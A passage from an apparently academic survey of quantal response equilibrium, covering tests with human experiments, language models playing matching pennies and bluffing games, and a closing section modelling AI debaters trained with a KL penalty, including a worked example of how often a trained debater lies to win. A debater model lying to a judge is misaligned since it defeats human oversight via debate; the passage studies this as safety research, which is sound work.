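Probability must move, on the whole, toward the actions whose expected payoffs rose. An experimenter can check this without knowing anything about the noise. Cycles through three or more games give further inequalities, known together as cyclic monotonicity, and *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) builds a statistical test from them. Its results suggest that behavior differs substantially between subjects. The derivation uses only the penalty, so a player who passes could have either noisy payoffs or an entropy bonus.

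Haile and colleagues propose a related test. They measure each action's expected payoff relative to the player's average over all actions, then rank the actions by how much this relative payoff rises from one game to another. Under the model, the probability of the top-ranked action must not fall between the two games, and neither must the combined probability of the top two, the top three, and so on.

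With two actions, both tests require a player to choose an action more often when its advantage is larger. The data from Goeree and Holt's three one-shot matching pennies games pass both tests. The table shows each action's advantage in cents, given the opponent's actual play.

| Row's payoff at Up-Left | Advantage of Up | Rows choosing Up | Advantage of Right | Columns choosing Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
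| 44 cents | −4.8 | 8% | −33.6 | 20% |
| 80 cents | −1.6 | 48% | −1.6 | 52% |
| 320 cents | 11.2 | 96% | 36.8 | 84% |

Another test removes actions instead of changing payoffs, and assumes only that the shocks on the remaining actions stay the same. Suppose a player with three actions chooses action 3 20% of the time, but 70% of the time when action 1 is removed and 60% when action 2 is removed. Then action 3 beats action 2 in 70% of cases, beats action 1 in 60%, and beats both in 20%. It would have to beat at least one of them in 70 + 60 − 20 = 110% of cases, which is impossible, so no distribution of shocks fits these choices.

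In a game, removing one player's action usually changes how the opponent plays. Haile and colleagues avoid this problem with games in which the opponent's payoffs do not depend on the player's choice, or in which the player moves first and the opponent sees the move. They consider this approach especially promising because its assumptions are weak.

### One temperature for both players

The table also allows a direct check on whether Row and Column have the same temperature. In the 320-cent game, 24 of 25 Rows chose Up (96%) and 4 of 25 Columns chose Left (16%). Up was therefore worth 0.16 × 320 + 0.84 × 40 = 84.8 cents to Row and Down 73.6, a difference of 11.2. Under the logit formula, the log of the odds equals λ times this difference, so

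λ for Row = ln(0.96/0.04) / 11.2 = 0.28 inverse cents.

Right was worth 36.8 cents more than Left to Column, so

λ for Column = ln(0.84/0.16) / 36.8 = 0.045 inverse cents.

Row's λ is about six times Column's. Neither 0.045 nor 0.28, used as λ for both players, gives a logit QRE close to what people did. The first gives 83% Up and 77% Right, and the second gives 59% Up and 87% Right.

Changing the shape of the noise would not help the model fit these choices. If both roles followed the same rule, and the probability of choosing the better action rose with its payoff advantage, Columns would choose their better action more reliably than Rows, because Columns had more at stake. Columns chose it less reliably, both here and in the 44-cent game.

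Row's λ in the 320-cent game, however, is sensitive to the choice of a single Column player. If one more Column player had chosen Left, the advantage of Up would have been 24 cents and Row's λ would have been 0.13. If one fewer had chosen Left, Down would have been the better action, and no positive λ could explain why almost every Row player chose Up. The 44-cent game gives firmer evidence, because Row's λ there stays between 0.37 and 0.80 if one Column player switches. The fitted temperatures in that game are about 2 cents for Row and 24 cents for Column, and Column's is nearly the same in the 320-cent game, at 22 cents.

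### Units and stakes

Since λ multiplies an amount of money, its value depends on the currency unit. A λ of 0.28 with payoffs in cents is the same as a λ of 28 with payoffs in dollars. If every payoff is multiplied by s and the choices stay the same, the fitted λ is divided by s. Values of λ from different papers can't be meaningfully compared until the payoffs are in the same units, and converting them can be hard. Ochs paid people in lottery tickets, and other experimenters pay for only one decision in ten.

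If τ is a fixed amount of money, raising the actual stakes, unlike changing the units, should move play toward Nash equilibrium. Quadrupling all payoffs, for example, has the same effect as dividing τ by four. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested this prediction in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000). In their game A, Row receives 90 cents at Up-Left and 10 cents at Down-Right, and Column receives 10 cents in each of the other two cells. The table gives the averages of the sessions that Goeree and colleagues list, along with the logit QRE at λ = 0.6 inverse cents, roughly the best shared value for game A.

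| Game | Observed: Up, Right | Logit QRE at λ = 0.6: Up, Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 64%, 77% | 67%, 89% |
| B: Column's payoffs × 4 | 63%, 76% | 55%, 90% |
| C: both players' payoffs × 4 | 59%, 75% | 55%, 90% |
| D: 40 cents in place of 90 | 55%, 68% | 61%, 79% |

Column's stakes are four times as high in game B as in game A. The model predicts that Column will therefore punish any excess of Up more reliably, and that Row will play Up 12 percentage points less often. The observed change was one point. McKelvey and colleagues concluded that the data give little support to the predicted effects of payoff size. Reducing Row's prize in game D did have an effect in the expected direction.

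Noise may instead grow in proportion to the stakes. Goeree and colleagues remark that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite experiments by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices became no less variable as payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred. A rule that makes choice probabilities proportional to a power of the payoff has this property, but adding a constant to every payoff then changes the choices. Friedman and Ward (2019) point out in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* that no QRE can be unaffected by both the scale of payoffs and an added constant. If only payoff differences matter and their scale does not, an advantage of one cent must have the same effect as an advantage of a hundred dollars, so larger mistakes would not be rarer, as they must be in a QRE.

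McKelvey and colleagues offered a different explanation, that people differ from one another, and a version of the model that allowed for this fitted significantly better. *Homogeneity Bias* notes that most experimenters nevertheless estimate a single logit parameter from a whole pool of subjects. That estimate can change with the stakes even when each person's λ stays the same. Suppose half the people choose at random (λ = 0) and the other half have λ = 4. When the better action has an advantage of 1, the pool chooses it 74% of the time, which gives a fitted λ of 1.05. If the advantage rises to 4, the pool chooses it 75% of the time, and the fitted λ drops to 0.27. The pooled temperature (1/λ) has almost quadrupled along with the stakes, although nobody's own temperature has changed.

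### Adding risk aversion

Goeree and colleagues instead replaced each money payoff x with a utility of x^(1−r), where r = 0 means risk neutrality and a larger r means more risk aversion. Risk aversion lowers the value of large payoffs relative to small ones, which reduces the own-payoff effect that ordinary logit QRE overstates.

Their strongest evidence comes from a game in which each player has a safe action, which pays 200 or 160 cents, and a risky one, which pays 370 or 10. Row's safe action is Up and Column's is Left. If the players are risk-neutral, monotonicity alone implies that Column chooses the risky action, Right, with probability q of at least one half. Suppose q were below one half. Up's advantage to Row, 320q − 170, would be negative, so Row would play Up with a probability p below one half. Right's advantage to Column, 170 − 320p, would then be positive, so Column would play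 Right more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption about q.

People in Column's role chose Right only 35% of the time, and less than half the time in all six sessions. If each session were equally likely to fall on either side of one half, the probability of this would be 1 in 64. A single game can thus count against every regular QRE, as long as the payoffs are known. Here they are known only in money, and risk aversion can explain the result.

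With r added, the three sets of experiments gave these estimates. The logit error is the temperature, in units of utility.

| Experiment | Risk aversion r | Logit error |
|---|---|---|
| Ochs's three games | 0.42 | 0.010 |
| Safe and risky actions | 0.44 | 0.150 |
| McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's games A–D | 0.43 | 0.042 |

The risk aversion estimates are almost identical, but the temperature varies by a factor of 15. Goeree and colleagues suggest that differences in payoff scale, subjects and procedures account for the variation. The people who played the safe-and-risky game also chose between lotteries with the same payoffs but without an opponent, and those choices gave an r of 0.31. This estimate gives independent support for including risk aversion in the model. Risk aversion also explains why the difference in stakes between games B and C had no effect. Larger payoffs sharpen Row's responses,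 but the curvature of utility nearly cancels this sharpening.

The same correction does not help with the one-shot 320-cent game. At r = 0.43, Down has a higher expected utility than Up against the Columns' actual choices, yet 96% of Rows chose Up. One more Column choosing Left would reverse that ranking, but the difference in expected utility would still be small, and fitting the 96% rate would still require a very low temperature for Row.

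### Experience and sampling error

As Haile and colleagues note, most experimenters estimate a new λ for each treatment, and several have found that λ changes as players gain experience. In Ochs's game, λ roughly doubled between rounds 17–32 and rounds 33–48. Using one fixed distribution for all treatments tests the model harder. Capra and colleagues did this successfully in the traveler's dilemma, but Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across the games they analyzed.

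Some of the variation in estimated λ is sampling error. Turocy simulated play of Ochs's game in a logit QRE with λ = 1.5. He drew 100 samples of 50 plays each and estimated λ from each sample by finding the best-fitting equilibrium. The estimates averaged 1.50, but their standard deviation was 0.78, and they ranged from 0 to 5.17. Half of them fell outside the interval from 1.05 to 1.88. With 50 plays per group, two groups of identical players can easily produce estimates of λ that differ by a factor of two.

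His other method fits logit responses to the observed frequencies. Its estimates averaged 1.35 and were the lower of the two in 86 of the 100 samples. The check on Goeree and Holt's games uses this method, with only 25 plays per role.

The sampling error in λ shrinks with the square root of the number of plays. For a block of 1,280 independent plays it would be about 0.15, far too small to explain a rise in λ from 1.57 to 3.31. But only sixteen people took part in each of Ochs's games, and repeated choices by the same few people aren't independent, so the true error is larger than 0.15.

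### When players misjudge each other

All these estimates assume that players know how often their opponents err. If they don't, the fitted λ partly measures mistaken beliefs. In the 320-cent game, suppose Rows expected Column to play Right 65% of the time instead of the actual 84%. Up's expected advantage would then be 72 cents instead of 11.2, and a λ of 0.044, about the same as Column's, would explain why 96% of Rows chose it. Mistaken beliefs explain less in the 44-cent game. If Rows expected Column to play Left and Right equally often, their λ would be 0.14, still more than three times Column's.

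Friedman and Ward asked subjects directly for their beliefs. The subjects played matching pennies with six different values of Row's prize, several times each and without learning any results. In each game they chose an action and stated how likely they thought each of the opponent's actions was. Payoffs were chances of winning a prize. Stated beliefs let an experimenter test separately whether people respond sensibly to what they believe and whether their beliefs are right.

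People became more likely to choose an action as its expected payoff under their beliefs rose, as responsiveness requires. Their beliefs also shifted in the same direction as opponents' actual behavior. But the data violated both requirements about levels. Monotonicity failed because, for some ranges of beliefs, row players chose the worse action more often than the better one. This happened where the better action was also more likely to pay nothing, and Friedman and Ward show that it can be explained by players valuing each additional unit of payoff less than the last.

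Beliefs were also biased, and differently in each role. Rows expected Column's play to be slightly closer to 50–50 than it was. Columns expected Row to pursue the larger prize almost every time, but Row's play was fairly even. Friedman and Ward attribute the difference to the role itself, since they assigned roles at random. Playing Row seems to make people think harder about the opponent, and subjects who had played Row also showed more strategic reasoning in unrelated games. A gap in fitted temperature between Row and Column might therefore come from how well each understands the other, even if both choose equally carefully.

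Removing either kind of noise from the data made the predictions much worse. Noise in actions mattered more for Rows, and noise in beliefs mattered more for Columns.

Some equilibrium models put the noise in players' beliefs. In noisy belief equilibrium, which Evan Friedman proposed in 2019, players choose exact best responses to random beliefs. These beliefs are correct at the median and shift when the opponent's behavior shifts. Rescaling payoffs or adding a constant to them doesn't change the model's predictions, so it avoids the difficulty with stakes. But it predicts that nobody takes an action that no reasonable belief could justify, and people in many experiments do. Friedman and Ward's model combines noisy beliefs with noisy actions.

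M equilibrium, which Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed in 2018, drops the temperature. It requires only that players choose actions more often the better they believe them to be, and that their beliefs rank the actions in the correct order. In Ochs's game with X = 4, this allows the same 15% of outcomes as regular QRE. Row may believe that the probability of Right is anything below 80%, however inaccurate, because Up is then still the better action. The model predicts a whole region, so it has no parameter to estimate, but it does not predict where in the region play will be. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* narrows regular QRE by adding axioms that treat players and actions alike, without assuming the logit formula.

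### Inferring payoffs and temperature together

In a laboratory the experimenter sets the payoffs and estimates the temperature. An observer outside the laboratory may know neither. The theorem of Haile and colleagues implies that without assumptions about the noise, behavior in one game reveals nothing at all about the payoffs. Under logit noise it reveals a good deal, because for any two actions a and b

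u(a) − u(b) = τ log( p(a)/p(b) ).

The observed probabilities depend on payoffs and temperature only through their ratio. As *Blind Inverse Game Theory* points out, careful players in a low-stakes game therefore look exactly like careless players in a high-stakes game. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge of the scale.

In the game with X = 4 and τ = 1, Row plays Up 72% of the time and Column plays Right 61%. An observer who knows every payoff except X can estimate it from these frequencies by assuming that both players have the same temperature. Right's advantage to Column is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44, and the log odds of Right are 0.447, so τ is about 0.98. Row's log odds of Up are 0.944, and Up's advantage is 0.39X − 0.61. Setting this advantage equal to 0.98 × 0.944 gives X = 3.9, which differs from 4 only because of rounding. If Row's temperature were half of Column's, the same choices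 would imply an X of about 2.8.

Larger games have too many unknowns for this method unless the payoffs follow some pattern. When both players have 20 actions, there are 400 payoffs and only 38 equations. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) and *Blind Inverse Game Theory* both assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights are unknown. The observed play must then be varied enough to determine every weight, which *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* states as a rank condition on a matrix. To recover τ as well, *Blind Inverse Game Theory* also assumes that the overall size of the weights is known and that play is not uniform. The errors in the weights and τ then shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed plays. If the assumed size is wrong by some factor, the estimated τ is wrong by the same factor, but the estimated relative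 importance of the features is unaffected.

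## Experiments with language models as players

In a logit QRE, players randomize independently of each other, make mistakes with large payoff losses less often than mistakes with small ones, and correctly anticipate how often their opponents err. Randomization is easier to check in language models than in people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations. Most models in these experiments respond strongly to their own payoffs. But much of the apparent randomness in their choices comes from changes in the question's wording, and their mistakes with large payoff losses are often more common than those with small ones.

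### Six models play matching pennies

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six models the matching pennies game that Goeree and Holt had used with people. The winner receives twice a base prize and the loser receives the base prize, except that Row receives k times the base prize at Up-Left, with k set to 2, 4 or 8. The base prize was $10, $100 or $1,000. (Foster calls Row's actions Top and Bottom.)

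Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, whose weights anyone can download, played both with reasoning, where a model writes out its thinking before it answers, and without it, where the model replies with a single letter. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash always reasoned. The prompt described a one-time choice against "another participant", named the actions with a pair of letters such as J and F, and did not mention randomizing. Foster used three pairs of letters, swapped which letter stood for which action, and changed which action came first, making 12 versions of every question. The first three models answered each version 40 times at each base prize, and the other three answered it 10 times.

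| With reasoning | Up, k = 4 | Up, k = 8 | Right, k = 4 | Right, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 52.6% | 53.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 66.4% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |

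At k = 8, the reasoning models chose Up in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% for people. In Column's role, Gemma 4 and Haiku also came close to people, who chose Right 84% of the time. Without reasoning, only Gemma 4 showed a clear own-payoff effect.

The models chose Up even though they could find the equilibrium. Foster read 28 replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and in every one the model computed the equilibrium mix correctly and then argued for a single action. In several replies, the model playing Column treated the larger equilibrium probability of Right as a reason to choose Right outright.

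Gemini reasoned inconsistently between roles. As Row, it usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Up worthwhile. As Column, it expected Row to try for the large prize, and at k = 4 and k = 8 it played Right every time. Foster points out that a level-1 Row and a level-2 Column would reason this way. Gemini also already knew something about the experiment, since it named Goeree or Holt in 42% of its Row replies at k = 4 with the $100 prize.

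### Fixed answers that average to one half

As Row, reasoning Gemma 4 chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies, and each action came first in half of them. At k = 2, it therefore played Up at exactly the equilibrium frequency of one half, without randomizing. The other five models chose the first action at least 96% of the time.

Without reasoning, the letters used to name the actions also affected the models' choices. Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was named J than when it was named F, and Nemotron chose an action 48 points more often when it was named Z than when it was named W. For each model, role and base prize at k = 4 and k = 8, Foster tested whether the 12 versions had the same choice probability, and rejected this in 35 of 36 cases.

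Pooling data in this way can make a fitted temperature meaningless. At k = 4 and a base prize of $100, Gemma 4 without reasoning always chose whichever action came first, Up or Down. Pooling the replies from both orders would give a 50–50 split, and a researcher might infer a lot of noise from it, even though the model always gave the same answer to each version of the question. The habit of choosing the first action works more like a reference policy that changes with the prompt than like noise.

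Wording can also make two players' choices correlated. In the same condition, Gemma 4 as Column played Left 77% of the time when Left came first and 1% when it came second. Suppose two copies play each other, with Up and Left both first in half of their games and both second in the rest. They would reach Up-Left in about 39% of games, while independent players with the same overall frequencies would reach it in 20%.

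A logit QRE cannot produce such a pattern, because it treats the two players' choices as independent. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, propose a model that can. It limits how much each player could gain by departing from each action, and picks the joint distribution of play with the highest entropy within those limits. They collected 201,600 one-shot choices from six deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in the games of Selten and Chmura. The correlated model fitted play between AI models better overall. The logit QRE fitted better in games between people and AI models, but Zhao and colleagues had constructed that data so that the two sides' choices were independent. Their model is also more flexible, because it has four adjustable limits in a two-action game, while a logit QRE has at most one precision parameter per player.

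### Costly mistakes and cheap ones

Foster's frequencies also allow a check on whether models make mistakes less often when those mistakes reduce their expected payoff more. If Column plays Right with probability q, Up is better than Down by k(1 − q) − 1 base prizes. If Row plays Up with probability p, Right is better than Left by 2p − 1 base prizes. The table applies these formulas to the four models for which Up was the better action at k = 8, assuming that each model plays a copy of itself.

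| Model, k = 8 | Loss from Down | Row plays Down | Loss from Left | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.3% | 0.99 | 14.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.34 | 5.0% | 0.90 | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.85 | 2.5% | 0.95 | 23.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.1% | 0.94 | 46.9% |

For Gemma 4, Haiku and Luna, the mistake that reduced payoff more was the more common one, as it was for people in this game. Fitting both of Gemma 4's error rates with logit responses would require a precision nearly 20 times as high for Row as for Column. For Nemotron, the mistake with the larger loss was less common, as expected, but as Column it mostly just chose the action that came first.

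Qwen3.8 and Gemini are even harder to reconcile with a QRE, because no regular QRE, including the logit version, allows a player to choose the worse of two actions more often than the better one. Their Columns played Right so often that Down was the better action for Row, yet their Rows played Up about 99% of the time. At k = 4 the same was true of Gemma 4 and Haiku, and Gemini again favored Up, though less strongly.

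However, the prompt did not say who the other participant was. A model that expected a human opponent could reasonably play Up at k = 8, because Up was slightly better against the people in Goeree and Holt's experiment. The frequencies rule out only a QRE between two copies of the same model.

Raising the base prize also tests the temperature. At k = 8 and a fixed temperature of $10, Row plays Up in the logit QRE 84% of the time when the base prize is $10 and 60% when it is $100. In Foster's data, a tenfold increase changed no model's average frequency by more than 4.4 points. The amount did matter in some cases, but without a trend. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 as Column at k = 8 played Right 79%, 60% and 75% of the time at $10, $100 and $1,000, so changing the amount seems to have affected play much as rewording the prompt would. The prizes were hypothetical, so this is weaker evidence than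 a similar result with real money.

### Instructions to randomize

A player can fail to mix because it chooses the wrong probabilities or because it cannot carry out the right ones. To distinguish these causes, Foster asked the models to choose between two letters, one of them with a stated probability from 1% to 99%, with no opponent and no prizes. When the letters had unequal probabilities, reasoning Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely one every time, so a model that should have chosen a letter two-thirds of the time always chose it.

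Seeing their own past choices did not make the models choose randomly. With a stated probability of one half, five of them switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices, which made each choice easy to predict from the last. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter.

Access to a random number generator solved most of this problem. When the models could request a number between 0 and 1, nearly all of them did so in nearly every case, and their average error fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0. Perfect randomizing would produce similar errors in samples like these.

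In matching pennies, the generator helped only the models that used it. The last two columns of the table show how much an opponent could earn above the equilibrium payoff. To estimate this, Foster used half of a model's replies to each prompt to find the opponent's best action, measured that action's payoff against the other half, and averaged the results over all versions of the game.

| Model | Draws a number (Row, k = 8) | Plays Up with generator (k = 8) | Opponent's gain without generator | Opponent's gain with generator |
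|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 55% | 26% | −2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 92% | 53% | 56% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 58% | 24% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8 | 55% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 78% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 | 1% | 99% | 24% | 11% |

When Haiku and Luna had the generator, the gains against them were statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the gain against Luna could be as high as 9%. Gemma 4 used the generator in almost every decision at k = 2, when neither action seemed better, but almost never at k = 8. It therefore failed to mix at k = 8 mostly because it did not choose the equilibrium strategy. Nemotron did draw numbers, but when it used them as Column, it played Right too rarely.

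### Does a fitted λ predict behavior?

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier attempt to rate models by fitting λ. The corrected study covers seven models and 1,855 interactions. In its bluffing game, each player draws a number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides which claims by the opponent to challenge. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points. A successful challenge transfers 4 points from the bluffer to the challenger, and a mistaken one transfers 2 points from the challenger to the other player. In the equilibrium they computed, players who draw a 1 or 2 always bluff and the others never do.

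In the original study, a limit on reply length left some reasoning models with no room to answer, and the software recorded a fixed move for each empty reply. These default moves made up 99.5% of Kimi K2's record in the bluffing game and 86% of GPT-5-mini's, so their fitted λ measured the software's default move rather than the models' play.

For the other five models, Pechon-Elkins and Chun predicted whether a player with a 1, 2 or 3 would bluff in games they had not used for fitting. The simplest prediction, a single bluffing rate for each model, did as well as or better than every equilibrium and QRE candidate. The best-fitting λ for the choice between bluffing and honesty was zero for almost every model, which means that QRE predicted a 50% chance of bluffing. GPT-4o-mini, for example, bluffed only 11% of the time. The average log-likelihood of its choices, where higher is better, was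 −0.36 with the single rate and −0.69 with QRE.

In equilibrium, players who draw a 1, 2 or 3 bluff two-thirds of the time on average. This rate predicted how often Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 bluffed as well as their own fitted rates did, because the fitted rates were close to two-thirds. But the equilibrium did not correctly predict which numbers they would bluff with. Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, although in equilibrium a player with a 3 never bluffs.

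This result is evidence against their estimate of λ more than against logit QRE itself. Their formula for expected payoffs was based on an earlier, mistaken description of the rules, and it used a fixed rule to guess how often the opponent would challenge. At the starting guess of 40%, the formula gives 3.2 points for a bluff from 1 to 6 and 1.24 for an honest claim of 1, but neither figure follows from the payoffs given to the models. A logit response to the real payoffs might have predicted better.

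The prompt's description of the game also affected GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate, which rose from 8% with the original story to 67% with a formal description. Haiku's rate stayed at 59%. Only the original story used the word "bluff", which may account for part of the difference.

### Logistic curves in simpler tasks

Language models have followed logit curves more closely in tasks without an opponent. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) told GPT-4o-mini how many red and blue balls were in each of two boxes and how likely each box was to be selected. They then told it the color of one ball and asked which box the ball came from. Across 400 scenarios with 20 replies each, the model chose a box more often when that box was more probable, roughly following a logistic curve. Because the task has no second player, the results can be evidence of a logit response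 but not of a logit QRE.

Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, tested four open-weight models on 144 games, which cover every way that two players with two actions each can rank the four outcomes without ties. In three of the models, the probability of choosing an action was a logistic function of its payoff advantage over the other action against an opponent who picks at random. The models' choices depended on this advantage about twice as strongly as people's did.

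This is a noisy level-1 model. Ferraz and colleagues could also detect from the models' internal activations whether the payoffs favored a particular action for the model itself, but they could not detect the opponent's incentive better than chance. The activations may still contain the opponent's incentive in a form that their simple method misses. The fourth model, GPT-OSS, always reasoned before answering, and its choices looked more like level 2.

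*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) fitted a truncated QRE to the play of 22 models in 13 one-shot games. In a truncated QRE, players have different precisions, and each believes that no opponent is more precise than they are, so players can hold mistaken beliefs that ordinary QRE excludes. Pechon-Elkins and Chun object that the study did not compare its fits with a simple fitted rate for each model or check for invalid replies. Models that seem to differ in strategic ability might therefore differ only in how often they favor a particular action.

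### Sampling temperature is not τ

Every value of λ in the audit also depends on the sampling temperature T, a setting outside the game. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each possible next token a score z and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(z/T). This rule has the same form as a logit response. If the scores were proportional to expected payoffs, λ would be proportional to 1/T, and Huang and colleagues make this assumption explicitly.

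But scores also depend on everything else that affects the text, including the order of the options and the letters that name them. Suppose one answer has a payoff advantage of d, and its name and position add b to its score. The log odds of this answer are then

(d/τ + b)/T.

Raising τ weakens only the influence of the payoff, while raising T weakens both influences equally, so of the two, only τ can change which answer is more likely.

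Raising the two temperatures can have opposite effects. In the earlier example, Row's reference policy plays Up 10% of the time, and Up has a payoff advantage of 1.5. With τ = 1, Row plays Up 33% of the time. Doubling τ lowers this to 19%, closer to the reference policy. Keeping τ at 1 but sampling at T = 2 raises it from 33% to 41%, closer to 50%.

When a model reasons before answering, T affects every token of the reasoning, and the final answer usually follows from the argument it has written, so no simple formula connects T to the probability of an action. In the box experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote out a calculation before answering. Its fitted λ was infinite at T = 0, 13.25 at T = 0.5 and 8.93 at T = 1. If λ were proportional to 1/T, halving T from 1 to 0.5 would have doubled λ. It rose by only 48%, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a doubling.

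Foster varied the sampling temperature for the models that answered without reasoning. As T rose from 0.25 to 1.25, Qwen3.8's less common answer to each prompt rose from an average of 9% of its replies to 31%. The added variety moved the frequency of each action toward 50%, which is the equilibrium for Row but not for Column when k is above 2. At k = 8, Qwen3.8's frequency of Up fell from 77% to 65%, closer to the equilibrium's 50%. Gemma 4's frequency of Right fell from 72% to 68% as T rose from 0.25 to 1.5, further from the equilibrium's 87.5%. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested Claude Haiku 4.5 at four sampling temperatures and found no clear pattern in its bluffing, but ten games at each temperature were too few to detect one.

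Sampling temperature does not reproduce the differences between people either. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) asked Qwen2.5 models to choose a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. People's guesses form several clusters, as if different people reason to different depths, but the largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.3. In a game about contributing to a common fund, a higher temperature only widened the spread around a single typical contribution.

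### Prompting and training

None of these researchers trained a model on the game it played. They only described the payoffs in a prompt, so winning or losing did not change the model. In a regularized game, the logit formula describes the strategies that training reaches if it converges. The weak response to larger prizes is therefore little evidence of how a trained player would respond to larger rewards.

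Training may still produce a mixed strategy in a model that fails to randomize on request. When a model answers with a single letter, training can adjust the probability of that letter directly, and an entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping both letters likely. To test the logit formula, a researcher would have to train two models against each other with known payoffs, τ and reference policies, then measure each model's choices separately for each wording of the prompt.

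## Treating trained debaters as noisy best-responders

If training with a KL penalty fully succeeds, the two debaters' policies form the equilibrium of the regularized game, and we can calculate how often they would lie and how often they would refute a lie. Actual training differs from this, and some of the differences reverse the predictions.

### From the training objective to an equilibrium

In the simplest debate, each debater writes one argument, so an action is a whole text and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over texts, which a language model provides. The payoff of a text is the judge's expected verdict, averaged over what the opponent might write. The reference policy ρ is the model that training starts from. The temperature τ is the KL coefficient divided by the reward for winning, so a coefficient of 0.5 and a reward of 10 give τ = 0.05.

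As before, the best response to a fixed opponent multiplies ρ's odds between any two texts by exp(d/τ), where d is now the difference between their expected verdicts. The resulting equilibrium is a logit QRE in McKelvey and Palfrey's sense only if ρ is uniform, and a language model's starting policy is very far from uniform.

When debaters take turns, the penalty applies to each speech given everything said before it. With one speech each, the result is agent QRE with a reference policy. In longer debates, a debater choosing an early speech also accounts for the penalties on its own later speeches, which agent QRE does not include. Not every training run has this penalty. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes debate and self-play training as using either ordinary policy-gradient updates or KL-constrained objectives.

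Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, give enough detail to calculate τ. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to debate questions about short stories. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Their method is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). It takes two speeches for the same side and adjusts the model until its preference between them matches the difference in the judge's confidence. Apart from a small extra term in the training objective, a model that fits every pair exactly satisfies

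log( p(a)/p(b) ) = log( ρ(a)/ρ(b) ) + (γ/β)·(c(a) − c(b)),

where c(a) is the judge's expected confidence in the debater's side after speech a, β is the KL coefficient and γ is the scale of the reward. They used β = 0.5 and γ = 7, so τ = β/γ = 1/14, or about 0.07. If one speech leaves the judge 60% confident and another 40%, training multiplies the odds on the better one by 16. The examples below use this temperature unless they state another.

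### The number of possible texts

The earlier bound on the gain from deviating, τ log n for n actions, is useless for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100 texts of 100 tokens, so log n = 100 × log 50,000 ≈ 1,082. At τ = 1/14 the bound is 77, but the gain can never exceed 1, the difference between certain defeat and certain victory.

The same number shows why a uniform reference policy would not work. Suppose about three tokens are sensible at each step, so that about e^110 (3^100) of the e^1,082 possible texts are sensible. Even if every sensible text won and all others lost, each sensible text would be only e^14 times as likely as a nonsensical one. Nonsensical texts outnumber sensible ones by a factor of about e^972, so the policy would almost always produce nonsense. For sensible text to be likely, τ would have to be below about 0.001.

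With a KL penalty, the bound is τ times the divergence from ρ that a deviation adds. This is a better measure because the starting model ρ already gives nonsense almost no probability. The bound is still large for a deviation to always writing one exact text. If ρ gives each token of a 100-token text a probability of one third, the divergence is 110 and the bound is 7.8.

But a debater can make a particular point without repeating one exact text, by writing as the starting model does when it makes that point. If the starting model makes the point with probability r, this policy's divergence from the starting model is log(1/r), however long the texts are. For a point that the starting model makes one time in ten, the debater could gain at most 0.16 in expected verdict by always making it. For a point it makes one time in a thousand, the bound is 0.49, which is still too weak to be reassuring.

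### A debater's honesty and its opponent's noise

An invented example shows what the equilibrium predicts. Alice answers a question, and Bob then criticizes her answer. An honest answer wins with probability only 0.7 because the judge is imperfect. A lie wins with probability 0.9 if Bob doesn't refute it and 0.1 if he does. Alice's starting model lies 10% of the time.

Refuting a lie is worth 0.8 to Bob, so training multiplies his odds of doing it by exp(0.8 × 14), or about 73,000. Alice's payoff from lying depends on how often he refutes her. The table shows the equilibrium for four starting models for Bob.

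| Bob's starting model refutes the lie | Trained Bob refutes it | Trained Alice lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 98.7% | 0.003% |
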